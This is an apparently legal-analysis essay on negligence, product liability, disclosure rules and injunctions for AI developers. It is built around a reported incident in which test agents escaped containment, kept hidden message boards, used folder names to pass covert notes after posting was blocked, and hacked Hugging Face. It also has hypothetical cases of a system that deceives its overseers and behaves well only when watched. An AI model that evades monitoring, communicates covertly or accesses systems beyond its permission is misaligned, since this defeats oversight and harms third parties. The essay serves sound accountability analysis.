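Hugging Face would face this problem even in a claim over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test with reduced safeguards, and the attack did not result from a sale to any customer. The same gap applies to models stolen from a developer's servers and probably to copies the developer sends to outside testers.

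Courts could extend strict product liability, as California's Supreme Court did in 1970 when it applied the rules to leases as well as sales. But a lease is still a way of supplying customers, and Ramakrishnan warns that dropping the commercial distribution requirement would also expose people whom few would want to hold liable. For example, a hobbyist who downloaded a free model and put it in an app might have to pay for harm caused by its defects. Ramakrishnan would leave internal testing to negligence law, which applies whether or not anyone sells the model.

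A developer faces no product liability while it tests a dangerous system privately, but may face it after releasing the system. Product liability therefore gives the developer a reason to test longer before selling, but not to make the tests safer.

### The European Union's revised directive

American judges disagree about whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier ones. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

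An injured person has to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires, and that the defect caused her damage, but she does not have to prove carelessness. Courts judging the product's safety must consider whether it can keep learning after its release.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect and its link to the damage. Once a claimant presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.

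The rule on technical complexity may matter most for AI. If complexity still makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that the defect or link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A manufacturer that controls a product after selling it, for instance through updates, can be liable for defects that arise later and for failing to provide an update needed for safety. These rules suit AI services, whose developers often change a model while customers are using it.

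Manufacturers have one defence that could defeat many claims about misalignment. They are not liable if they show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the product was under their control. A developer therefore cannot rely on its own ignorance of what was known elsewhere. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

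The directive protects a narrower range of claimants and losses. Only people can claim, not companies. They can recover for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. They cannot recover for financial loss alone.

Internal use is less clearly exempt in the EU than in America. Under the directive, manufacturers include companies that develop products for their own use, and a product can count as "put into service" when a company first uses it commercially in the EU without selling it. An AI agent answering a company's customers in Paris could qualify, but a research test in San Francisco would not.

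The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims that do depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Companies cannot use the product directive, and the withdrawal means that those injured by AI will not get the proposal's help with evidence.

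### Cases B and D

Strict liability is of little help to the firm in case B. The agent altered or copied data but injured nobody and damaged no equipment, so section 20 probably does not apply. If the developer was testing the agent internally, American product law does not apply either. If a customer had bought the agent, the developer could still argue that investigation and repair costs are purely financial losses. In Europe, the firm cannot claim under the directive because it is a company. An employee might have a claim if the agent deleted her family photographs from the firm's server, but not if it only copied them.

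The sick participants in case D have much stronger claims because they suffered bodily injury. They could argue that deploying a system capable of deceiving its overseers was abnormally dangerous, and that this danger caused their injuries. A judge might respond that recruiting volunteers with software is an ordinary business activity. Their product claim against the developer looks more promising, if the developer sold the system to the deployer and the state treats software as a product. They would argue that a recruitment system that lies to volunteers is less safe than people expect. In California, the developer might have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

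Under the European directive, they could ask for the system's logs and argue that deceiving volunteers was an obvious malfunction. The developer would reply that no test then known to science could have found the fault, since the system behaved well whenever anyone was watching. That defence would fail if a published method could have exposed the fault, even one the developer had never heard of. Using the system would not normally make the company running the trial a manufacturer, so claims against it would depend on national law.

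## What changes once the developer knows

A company facing its first lawsuit over a new kind of failure can argue that nobody foresaw what the agent would do, or that no known test would have exposed the fault. Those arguments are much harder to make once somebody has caught the failure, because the developer then has what lawyers call notice, meaning that it knows about the danger or knows enough that it ought to find out. The next victim can show jurors the company's own incident report, so she does not have to persuade them that a reasonable company would have predicted the problem.

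A plaintiff has to show that the earlier failure was similar enough to the one that harmed her. A report that a model cheated on a coding test would hardly warn its developer that the model might cut off a hospital's power. General warnings are even weaker evidence. In the ChatGPT case, the Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of disregarding repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. California points out that OpenAI had itself warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A record of a specific model escaping from a specific test would help a plaintiff more than either set of warnings.

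### Duties after the sale

Under section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a seller must warn customers about a danger it discovers after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. The duty depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify the people who need the warning and assume they are unaware of the danger, whether they could act on a warning, and whether the risk justifies the effort of warning them. A developer that runs its model on its own servers usually has its customers' email addresses, so it would struggle to justify not warning them, but a developer that let anyone download the model may not know who has it.

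Section 11 on recalls is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a regulator has ordered the recall under a statute or regulation, or if the seller started a recall voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. California goes further and lets a plaintiff argue that a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or repaired the product without an order. Withdrawing an online model is also far easier than repairing two million cars, although it may hurt customers who rely on the model.

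A developer that carries on after learning of a danger can be reckless rather than just careless, which makes punitive damages possible. Under the American Law Institute's definition, a reckless person knows of the risk, or knows facts that would make it obvious to others in the same position. The precaution must also be so easy, compared with the danger, that failing to take it shows indifference.

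### General Motors' ignition switch

In 2002 General Motors approved an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of position, which cut the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. In 2004 and 2005 engineers investigated complaints about stalling but rejected the proposed fixes, one of which would have added about a dollar to the cost of each car. In December 2005 the company told dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings. The following year an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, which confused later investigators.

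Brooke Melton died in Georgia in March 2010 when her 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt crashed. Her parents sued, and their expert compared the car's ignition switch with a newer one and found that General Motors had changed the design. The company settled for $5 million in 2013. In February 2014 it began a recall that grew to 2.6 million cars.

A compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid about $595 million. In September 2015 General Motors agreed to pay another $900 million to resolve a federal criminal case. Prosecutors had found that some employees knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable airbags, but the company did not tell its regulator until February 2014.

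The early mistake looks like ordinary carelessness, because many engineers saw stalling as an inconvenience and did not realise that it disabled the airbags. By 2012, that excuse no longer applied. The case is less encouraging about deterrence, because the large payments came about nine years after engineers first considered a fix.

### What OpenAI's staff knew in July 2026

OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, two days after taking the compromised software offline. Whether that was reckless depends on what its staff had understood by then.

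OpenAI staff noticed in May that agents were using the software to reach other agents and the internet, and blocked this access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, which summarises the company's August report. The agents kept finding other ways out. When their traffic caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response did not know about the hidden message board or why it mattered.

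Two OpenAI employees had given a somewhat different impression at a security conference three weeks earlier. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they described an internal security incident on 4 July, after which the company stopped the agents from posting messages. The agents responded by creating folders and using their names as messages. If that is right, somebody at OpenAI knew about the message board before the tests restarted.

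Both accounts could be true if one team dealt with the messages and another with the outage. The law usually treats what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge, so OpenAI could not escape a negligence claim just because the May discovery never reached the July team. Recklessness is harder to prove, because some courts refuse to combine what different people knew and require at least one person who knew enough to see the danger. That rule gives more protection to companies whose teams do not talk to each other.

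OpenAI can also argue that it had notice of a different problem, since its technical report attributes the final escape to "a separate, previously unknown vulnerability" in the same software. A plaintiff would reply that the danger was that the agents kept looking for a way out, which staff had seen since May. OpenAI also admits in the report that the guardrails it uses in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Blocking the agents would have spoiled a test of their hacking ability, but OpenAI could perhaps have used the guardrails just to raise an alarm.

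The published evidence makes a good case for carelessness. It leaves recklessness open, at least until somebody has questioned the staff under oath.

OpenAI's position is worse for later incidents. California accuses the company of testing increasingly powerful models despite evidence that its security could not reliably contain them, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. On 20 September, an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. The state alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in, IBTimes UK reported. If that agent had hurt somebody, OpenAI could not have said that it had never seen such an escape before.

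### How long victims have to sue

Every claim has a time limit, which in California is two years for most bodily injuries. Courts often delay the start until the victim suspects wrongdoing or reasonably should, because otherwise she could lose her claim before learning that she had one. A participant in case D might think for years that she had merely been unlucky with a drug. Her two years would probably start when she had reason to suspect that the trial had deceived her.

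Under both the California and the federal computer-intrusion statutes, the time can run from the discovery of the damage instead of from the intrusion.

The time limit for suing can start before the victim knows whose agent caused the harm. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), a woman sued over a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. The California Supreme Court held that she had sued too late, because the time limit started when she suspected wrongdoing, even though she did not know which company had made the drug. A firm that finds an unidentified agent in its computers is in a similar position. It can sue an unnamed defendant and add the name later, and in *Bernson v. Browning-Ferris* (1994) the court allowed extra time in rare cases where the defendant had deliberately hidden its identity. That exception would not cover a developer that simply failed to notice its agents' activity.

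The European Union's revised directive is more favorable to victims. Its three-year limit for suing starts only when the injured person knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the responsible company. The right to sue normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### Getting the records

Most of the evidence about an AI failure is on the developer's computers. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before trial. This process, called discovery, could give a plaintiff the agents' logs, staff messages about alerts, test results and drafts of incident reports.

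Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, sees two benefits in California's suit, discovery and an order for better monitoring. He told Myrow, in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that discovery might produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow adds that the public may learn little if the case settles first. OpenAI denies that it stonewalled the state and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times.

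A company that expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant records. The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August warned Altman that failing to preserve documents could bring sanctions, and their demand covered pre-release models, safety policies and testing procedures, according to Forkast. If a company deliberately destroys evidence, a court can let jurors assume that the evidence would have hurt the company's case.

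Companies can withhold some documents. Attorney-client privilege covers confential communications made to get legal advice, and a separate rule protects material prepared for litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. If an engineer tells a lawyer that she saw an alert on 4 July, that conversation can stay private, but she still has to answer if a plaintiff asks whether she saw it.

After a hacker took data about roughly 100 million Americans from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. The bank claimed that Mandiant's report was protected from disclosure, but a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over. Mandiant already had a contract to do similar work for the bank, and the bank would have needed such a report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. An AI developer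 that routinely investigates every serious incident would probably have to hand over its reports too.

### Repairs made after an accident

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars plaintiffs from using a company's later safety measures to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, companies might hesitate to make repairs for fear that jurors would treat them as admissions of fault. Plaintiffs can still use the measures for other purposes, such as rebutting a company's claim that a precaution was impossible.

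California's version, Evidence Code section 1151, covers negligence and other culpable conduct. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that the section does not apply to strict product liability. The plaintiff blamed an accident on his vehicle's aluminium gearbox, and the court let him show that the manufacturer had later switched to iron. The judges doubted that a mass producer would leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of a fix from one jury. If a developer retrains a chatbot after a user is hurt, a plaintiff in a California product case could therefore use the improved version as evidence against it.

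OpenAI has since tightened its network controls, expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and centralised its response to incidents. LASST could not use those changes to prove that the company had been careless. But the rules protect only changes made after the harm. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised software before the agents entered Hugging Face, so jurors could hear about that repair. Many federal courts also admit a company's findings about what went wrong, because they treat investigations differently from repairs.

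### Why a company might prefer not to know

Because knowing about a fault helps plaintiffs, a company may be tempted not to look for one. Suppose a system has a fault that will do $40 million of harm and would cost $15 million to fix. If the developer never tests for it, victims have a 25 percent chance of proving that it should have, so the developer expects to pay $10 million. If it tests, finds the fault and releases the system anyway, victims have a 90 percent chance of winning, and it expects to pay $36 million. Finding and fixing the fault costs $15 million, which is less than the developer expects to pay if it knowingly releases the faulty system, but more than if it never tests.

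A few changes would reverse this incentive. If victims had an even chance of proving that a reasonable company would have tested, not testing would carry an expected cost of $20 million, and testing would be cheaper. Under strict liability, the company would owe the full $40 million whether or not it had tested. Published tests also help, because a plaintiff can ask why the developer did not run a check that its competitors run. Delangue told Forlini that reviewing agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring" and that he did not know why the leading laboratories neglected it. Similar testimony from an expert witness would increase the liability a developer could expect for failing to check.

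A company can also look for problems but write little down. General Motors' own inquiry found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. A 2008 training presentation told staff to avoid words such as "defect" and to write "issue" instead of "problem".

Something similar happens after cyberattacks. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators and insurers, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often restrict who may see the findings and tell investigators not to recommend improvements. Sometimes they forbid a written report. This may strengthen the victim's position in court but leave it less sure what to fix. Interviews cannot show how many later attacks this causes, but AI companies use many of the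 same kinds of lawyers and investigators.

OpenAI's disclosures also show that a company's candour can be used against it in a lawsuit. Bonta's complaint cites the company's own research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, the Associated Press reported. A general counsel might conclude that publishing less is safer. Even so, after OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records and revealed hacking incidents too, according to Faegre Drinker. Fear of liability evidently does not always prevent disclosure, at least when there is already widespread scrutiny.

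### What other fields have tried

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration. The system has collected more than two million reports, so this promise seems to persuade people to report. But the promise protects individuals from their regulator, and it does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI company worried about damages would want protection from civil lawsuits instead.

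Most American states promise doctors that patients cannot use certain apologies as evidence in a lawsuit. Many of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault. Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi (2019) studied a national insurer's claims and found no reduction in surgeons' liability. For doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment, perhaps because patients learned from an apology about mistakes they would otherwise have missed.

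After the University of Michigan's hospitals adopted a policy of admitting errors and offering compensation, lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters (Kachalia et al., 2010). Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop. Still, disclosure seems to work better when the victim gets money as well as an apology.

### Laws that require a report

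A legislature can also require companies to disclose some failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most computationally intensive models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

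The definition leaves out many near misses. It covers theft of a model or loss of control over one only if somebody is hurt or killed. It covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' hidden messages and escapes met this last description, and lawyers could argue either way about whether they did.

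New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have covered some near misses more clearly, including a model acting on its own in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law is closer to California's.

California can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For companies of that size, the bad publicity from a concealed incident may matter more than these fines. Victims cannot sue under either law for a missing report. However, both laws require developers to publish a safety policy, which could help victims show that a developer broke its own rules.

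Illinois' SB 315 uses audits, whose findings give a company notice of problems whether or not its managers wanted to look for them. Auditors also ask for records, which makes it harder for a company to avoid keeping any. But as with internal reports, a company may share as little as it can if it expects plaintiffs to read the audit.

Whistleblowers can disclose what a company does not record. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff responsible for managing safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, and it lets those staff sue for retaliation. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. An engineer in another department may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

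Legislators could encourage candid reporting by keeping incident reports out of court. Plaintiffs suing for damages over a plane crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions, though they can use much of the factual evidence its investigators collect. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure similarly protects the report a company sends to the government but not the underlying records. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests but does not stop plaintiffs from seeking the same information from the developer.

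Protecting the report but not the logs seems a reasonable compromise for AI. Engineers could write frankly about what went wrong, and a victim's own expert could still reconstruct the failure from the logs. But protecting the report would make it harder to prove that the company had notice of the danger, since the clearest evidence that managers understood a danger is often the memo explaining it to them. A court could address this by letting plaintiffs establish when the company learned of the failure, even if they could not read its analysis.

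### Case A after the test

The deception the developer found in case A has hurt nobody, so no time limit for suing has started. But if the developer releases the system and the same kind of deception injures someone, her lawyer will ask for the test result first. The developer could hardly call the deception unforeseeable, and if it had ignored a cheap precaution, jurors might find the developer reckless.

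A developer that knows of a dangerous fault would have to warn existing customers if an earlier version on the market had the same fault and posed a substantial risk. It might not have to tell the government, because SB 53's reporting requirement excludes deception that appears in a test designed to provoke it, and a careful developer is most likely to find deception through such a test. A developer that found the same behaviour during ordinary internal use might have to report it if the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

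## Court orders and government suits before a disaster

Nobody can collect damages for the deception in case A, however much the developer knew, because it has not hurt anyone. But judges can sometimes forbid conduct that only threatens harm. These orders matter most when damages would come too late, for instance because the disaster would bankrupt the developer.

### How likely, how grave and how soon

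A plaintiff who wants an injunction normally has to show that she faces harm that money could not repair, that the order would prevent more hardship than it causes, and that it would not hurt the public interest. If she wants it before trial, she must also show that she will probably win. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a dispute over naval sonar and whales, the US Supreme Court held that the harm must be likely, not just possible. A private plaintiff who gets an order before trial usually has to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be a mistake. Few nonprofits could afford a bond that covered a halt in OpenAI's research.

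California makes it easier for governments to get court orders. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a public body must show that it will probably prove a violation of a law that provides for injunctions. The court then presumes that the danger to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant shows that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a court closed a landfill largely because of the harm it might cause. SCA was burying PCBs and other toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine, at a site partly inside an Illinois village, with the approval of state and federal regulators. The village sued in 1977, within months of the site's opening. Its experts testified that the ground above the mine would sink, crack the trenches and let chemicals into the groundwater, and that some of the chemicals might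 react and explode. SCA's experts disagreed. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered the company to close the site and dig up and remove the waste, and the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order.

The majority thought it highly probable that the landfill would become a nuisance if the chemicals escaped, but that finding leaves out how likely they were to escape. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but proposed a sliding scale that would let a court act on a smaller probability if the possible harm was more severe. His rule would suit AI better, since hardly anyone could prove that a particular system will probably cause a catastrophe. But he wrote only for himself, and the majority had also found that the landfill was already a nuisance. Both facts weaken the case as support for stopping a purely future harm.

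Courts can also give a defendant time to fix a danger that is serious but not urgent. In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), a plant in Minnesota was dumping 67,000 tons of mining waste a day into Lake Superior. The waste contained fibres resembling asbestos, and nobody could say how likely they were to cause cancer in people who drank the water. The trial judge closed the plant immediately. A federal appeals court let it reopen but required the company to stop the dumping within a reasonable time, relying partly on a statute about pollution that endangers health. A judge who was unsure how much risk an AI developer posed could similarly let it continue its research but require it, for example, to move its hacking tests to isolated machines by a fixed date.

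### Proving a danger that experts dispute

To apply Justice Ryan's sliding scale, a judge needs to know the probability of disaster, and experts on misalignment disagree enormously about it. Suppose a state asks a judge to stop a training run for six months. The delay would cost the developer $300 million, and the feared disaster would cost $1 trillion. If stopping the run removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of the disaster, it prevents $1 billion of expected harm, more than three times the developer's loss. If the chance is one in a million, it prevents only $1 million. A judge who heard a respectable expert for each figure would probably refuse the order, because the state has to prove its case.

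Courts are reluctant to act on fears that rest on theory alone. In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it created a black hole that swallowed the Earth. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2010 that Wagner's "speculative fear of future harm" did not give him standing. Another Hawaii resident, Tamlyn Hunt, has asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state because they pose an "imminent and potentially irreversible" risk, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. Hunt can cite far more experts than Wagner could, but still has to connect their warnings to an imminent injury in Hawaii.

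Florida's motion has a similar weakness. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the motion quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Florida also argues that OpenAI admits it does not fully know how its service works. These statements may persuade a judge that the subject is serious, but they don't show how likely the next model is to hurt someone in Florida.

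A record of incidents is much better evidence. According to Constantin, LASST argues that OpenAI's agents will probably break out again unless the court acts, and more than 80 admitted losses of control make that easy to believe. Johnson notes that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A plaintiff could use this to argue that the remaining safeguards are weak. California's accusation that OpenAI has withheld information might persuade a judge to order disclosure, but it does little to prove the danger.

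California judges refuse an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if the conduct has stopped and is unlikely to happen again, so OpenAI will point to its new safeguards. The state can reply that another agent escaped on 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack.

A plaintiff could probably prove that agents will break into more computers, but not that a misaligned system will cause a catastrophe. A court order against break-ins might also reduce the larger risk, since an agent that cannot leave its test environment has fewer ways to do serious damage.

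### Public nuisance

Public nuisance is an old ground for suing over dangers that many people share, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. In California, the government must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. The attorney general, district attorneys and many city and county lawyers can sue. A private party can sue only if the nuisance injured it in a different way from everyone else. Hugging Face could probably show such an injury, but LASST would find it difficult.

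In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), California's best-known modern case of this kind, ten cities and counties sued makers of lead paint that was still poisoning children decades after its manufacture. The trial judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to inspect homes and remove the hazard. An appeals court agreed that the companies were responsible, because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous, but it limited the fund to homes built before 1951. A judge then reduced the sum to about $409 million, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

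The payment was for abatement (removing the nuisance), not damages. It went towards making homes safe, including homes where no child had yet fallen ill. This makes public nuisance claims attractive to a government that wants to act before an AI disaster.

Courts elsewhere have been less willing to allow public nuisance claims. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million over its marketing of opioid painkillers, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2021. It held that public nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products, partly because the company had no control over the pills once it had sold them. Two Ohio counties won $650 million from the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart, but in 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the state's product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims over the sale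 of products.

California's case against OpenAI is mostly about testing, so it avoids the main objections in both states. OpenAI had not sold the agents to anyone, and they were running on its own systems, so it could have stopped them much more easily than Johnson & Johnson could have stopped the misuse of pills. In this respect it resembles the owner of the Wilsonville landfill. Florida's nuisance claim is about a chatbot that millions of people use, so it is more vulnerable to the reasoning in the opioid cases.

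Bonta still has to identify a public right. The Oklahoma judges distinguished harm to the public from harm to many individuals, and OpenAI can argue that a break-in wrongs only the computer's owner. California's evidence of wider disruption may help. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports allegations that RubyGems suspended new registrations for five days in May and that its administrators removed more than 500 packages. The state also argues that organisations should not have to pay to protect themselves from other people's unsafe experiments. Thousands of programmers rely on RubyGems, but a judge may hesitate to equate their inconvenience with poison in children's bedrooms.

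### What the Unfair Competition Law offers

California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court act against anyone who "proposes to engage" in a practice the law forbids, so the government can sue before the practice begins. The government also does not have to show that anyone lost money. A private plaintiff does, but one who wins can get an injunction that protects the wider public.

Neither can recover damages. Restitution, the return of what the defendant took, would give Hugging Face little because OpenAI did not take its money. Only governments can collect the civil penalties. Since 2024, the attorney general has also been able to seek the defendant's profits from the misconduct.

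A government can use the statute to get a safety improvement for people who have not been hurt. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office relied on this law and a related one on false advertising to sue Hyundai and Kia for selling cars that were too easy to steal. In December 2025 the companies agreed to install a free security update and to compensate eligible owners whose cars thieves had damaged, according to the California Department of Justice. That case involved a known weakness with a known repair, but a state that wants OpenAI to make its models trustworthy cannot specify what update would achieve that.

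### Could a judge enforce the orders?

An injunction must state clearly what it forbids, because a defendant who violates it can be fined or even jailed. Judges therefore dislike what they call "obey the law" injunctions, which only repeat a statute.

LASST's proposed ban on knowingly accessing computers without authorisation comes close to this. It largely repeats the state's computer-intrusion law, including the word "knowingly". If OpenAI's staff did not know that their agents had escaped, the company could argue that it had broken neither the order nor the statute. An order without that word would cover every accident, and a judge might think it unfair to punish a company for something it had tried to prevent.

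The meaning of "authorisation" is also open to dispute. In the case over Perplexity's shopping agent, a federal trial judge found that the agent might be accessing customers' accounts illegally because Amazon had forbidden it, even though the customers had given permission, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit lifted the judge's order five months later. If judges disagree about one agent on one website, an order covering every agent and every computer would produce many more disputes.

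LASST also wants changes to what it calls unsafe development practices, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. That request could lead to a more useful order if the group names the practices. For example, a judge could bar OpenAI from running hacking tests with reduced safeguards on any machine connected to the internet and require it to store the agents' logs where the agents can't alter them, and an inspector could check that OpenAI complied with both requirements.

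Florida's request to bar new OpenAI models without independent safeguards and approval is clear about the basic prohibition but vague about almost everything else. Developers constantly retrain and adjust models, but the request does not define when an adjusted model counts as new, or specify who would approve models and what standard they would have to meet. Without a standard, the judge would give a private organisation the power to close OpenAI's main business. Florida judges must describe in reasonable detail the acts an order forbids, so this order would have to be much more specific than the request.

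In a lawsuit about harm to Floridians, a judge in Highlands County would also be deciding what a San Francisco company may build for the whole world. The order would bind only OpenAI, although the company wants rules for the whole industry. That position is self-serving but partly right, because if OpenAI stopped and its competitors did not, its customers could switch to systems that might be no safer. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI has also argued that releasing AI widely makes the world safer by helping people prepare for it.

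Even a clear order needs someone to enforce it. After a jury convicted the utility PG&E of safety crimes connected to a gas explosion that killed eight people, federal judge William Alsup supervised the company's probation for five years. He had a monitor, the power to add conditions and an unusual interest in technical detail. In that time, by his count, PG&E's equipment started at least 31 wildfires, which killed 113 people. When the probation ended in 2022, he called the company a "continuing menace to California". A civil injunction would give a judge no more control than criminal probation does, and AI models change far faster than power lines.

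The penalties for disobeying an injunction may not deter a large developer. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $6,000 for each intentional violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. At the maximum rate, a company that ignored an order for a year would owe about $2.2 million. Judges can also jail people for contempt of court, which might concern executives more.

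### The power California nearly gave its attorney general

California's legislature tried to write clearer rules in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have had to adopt a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A court applying that rule would have had to examine the decision to deploy, which Weil expects judges to avoid in negligence cases.

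As first written, the bill let the attorney general sue a developer for breaking the bill's rules before anyone was hurt. The court could issue an injunction or impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model. For a model that cost $1 billion, the maximum penalty would have been $100 million.

Anthropic asked legislators to change this in July 2024. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so the state should not punish companies before a catastrophe for choosing the wrong ones. It preferred to hold companies responsible for the catastrophes they caused, so that the threat of liability would make them careful. Supporters of the original bill answered that some catastrophes would leave nobody able to pay or sue, so a penalty afterwards would be too late.

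Legislators accepted much of Anthropic's argument in August. The amended bill allowed penalties if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, and it still allowed injunctions. News reports that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe were therefore slightly overstated. After the amendments, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, while OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed.

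Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in dangerous settings, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as harmful. SB 53, which he signed a year later, lets the state fine large developers for breaking their own published safety policies. The state can therefore act before anyone is hurt, but it has few commitments to enforce if a developer's policies promise little.

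Two years after the veto of SB 1047, Bonta is asking a San Francisco court for something similar under much older laws. He can argue that unsafe testing should stop without relying on the bill. But the bill would have defined the danger and listed duties. Without it, the judge has to work out how a careful AI laboratory behaves from general words such as "unfair" and "unreasonable".

### Trying these remedies on cases A and C

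In Case A, a private plaintiff has no claim while the system stays inside the company. The state could ask for an order if the developer planned to sell the system, and the developer's own test would be excellent evidence because it concerns one model and one kind of behaviour. The order could be equally specific, forbidding the sale of that model until an independent tester found that it no longer deceived its operators, though the system might fool the tester too. The state would also have to learn about the fault in time, most likely from a whistleblower or a subpoena. If the developer advertised the system as honest, the state could challenge that claim under the Unfair Competition Law without proving that a disaster was likely.

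Case C looks more like the Wilsonville landfill, because a power cut at a hospital would physically endanger many people. Somebody has stopped the agent, though, so the state must show that some danger remains or that the failure will probably recur. The agent may have left hidden accounts behind, as intruders often do, or copied passwords to places nobody has searched. A judge could make the developer pay to find and remove these, much as the paint companies paid to remove lead. If the developer has already cleaned up and fixed the flaw, the judge may refuse to grant an order. If the judge grants one, it may only require precautions that the developer should have taken from the start.

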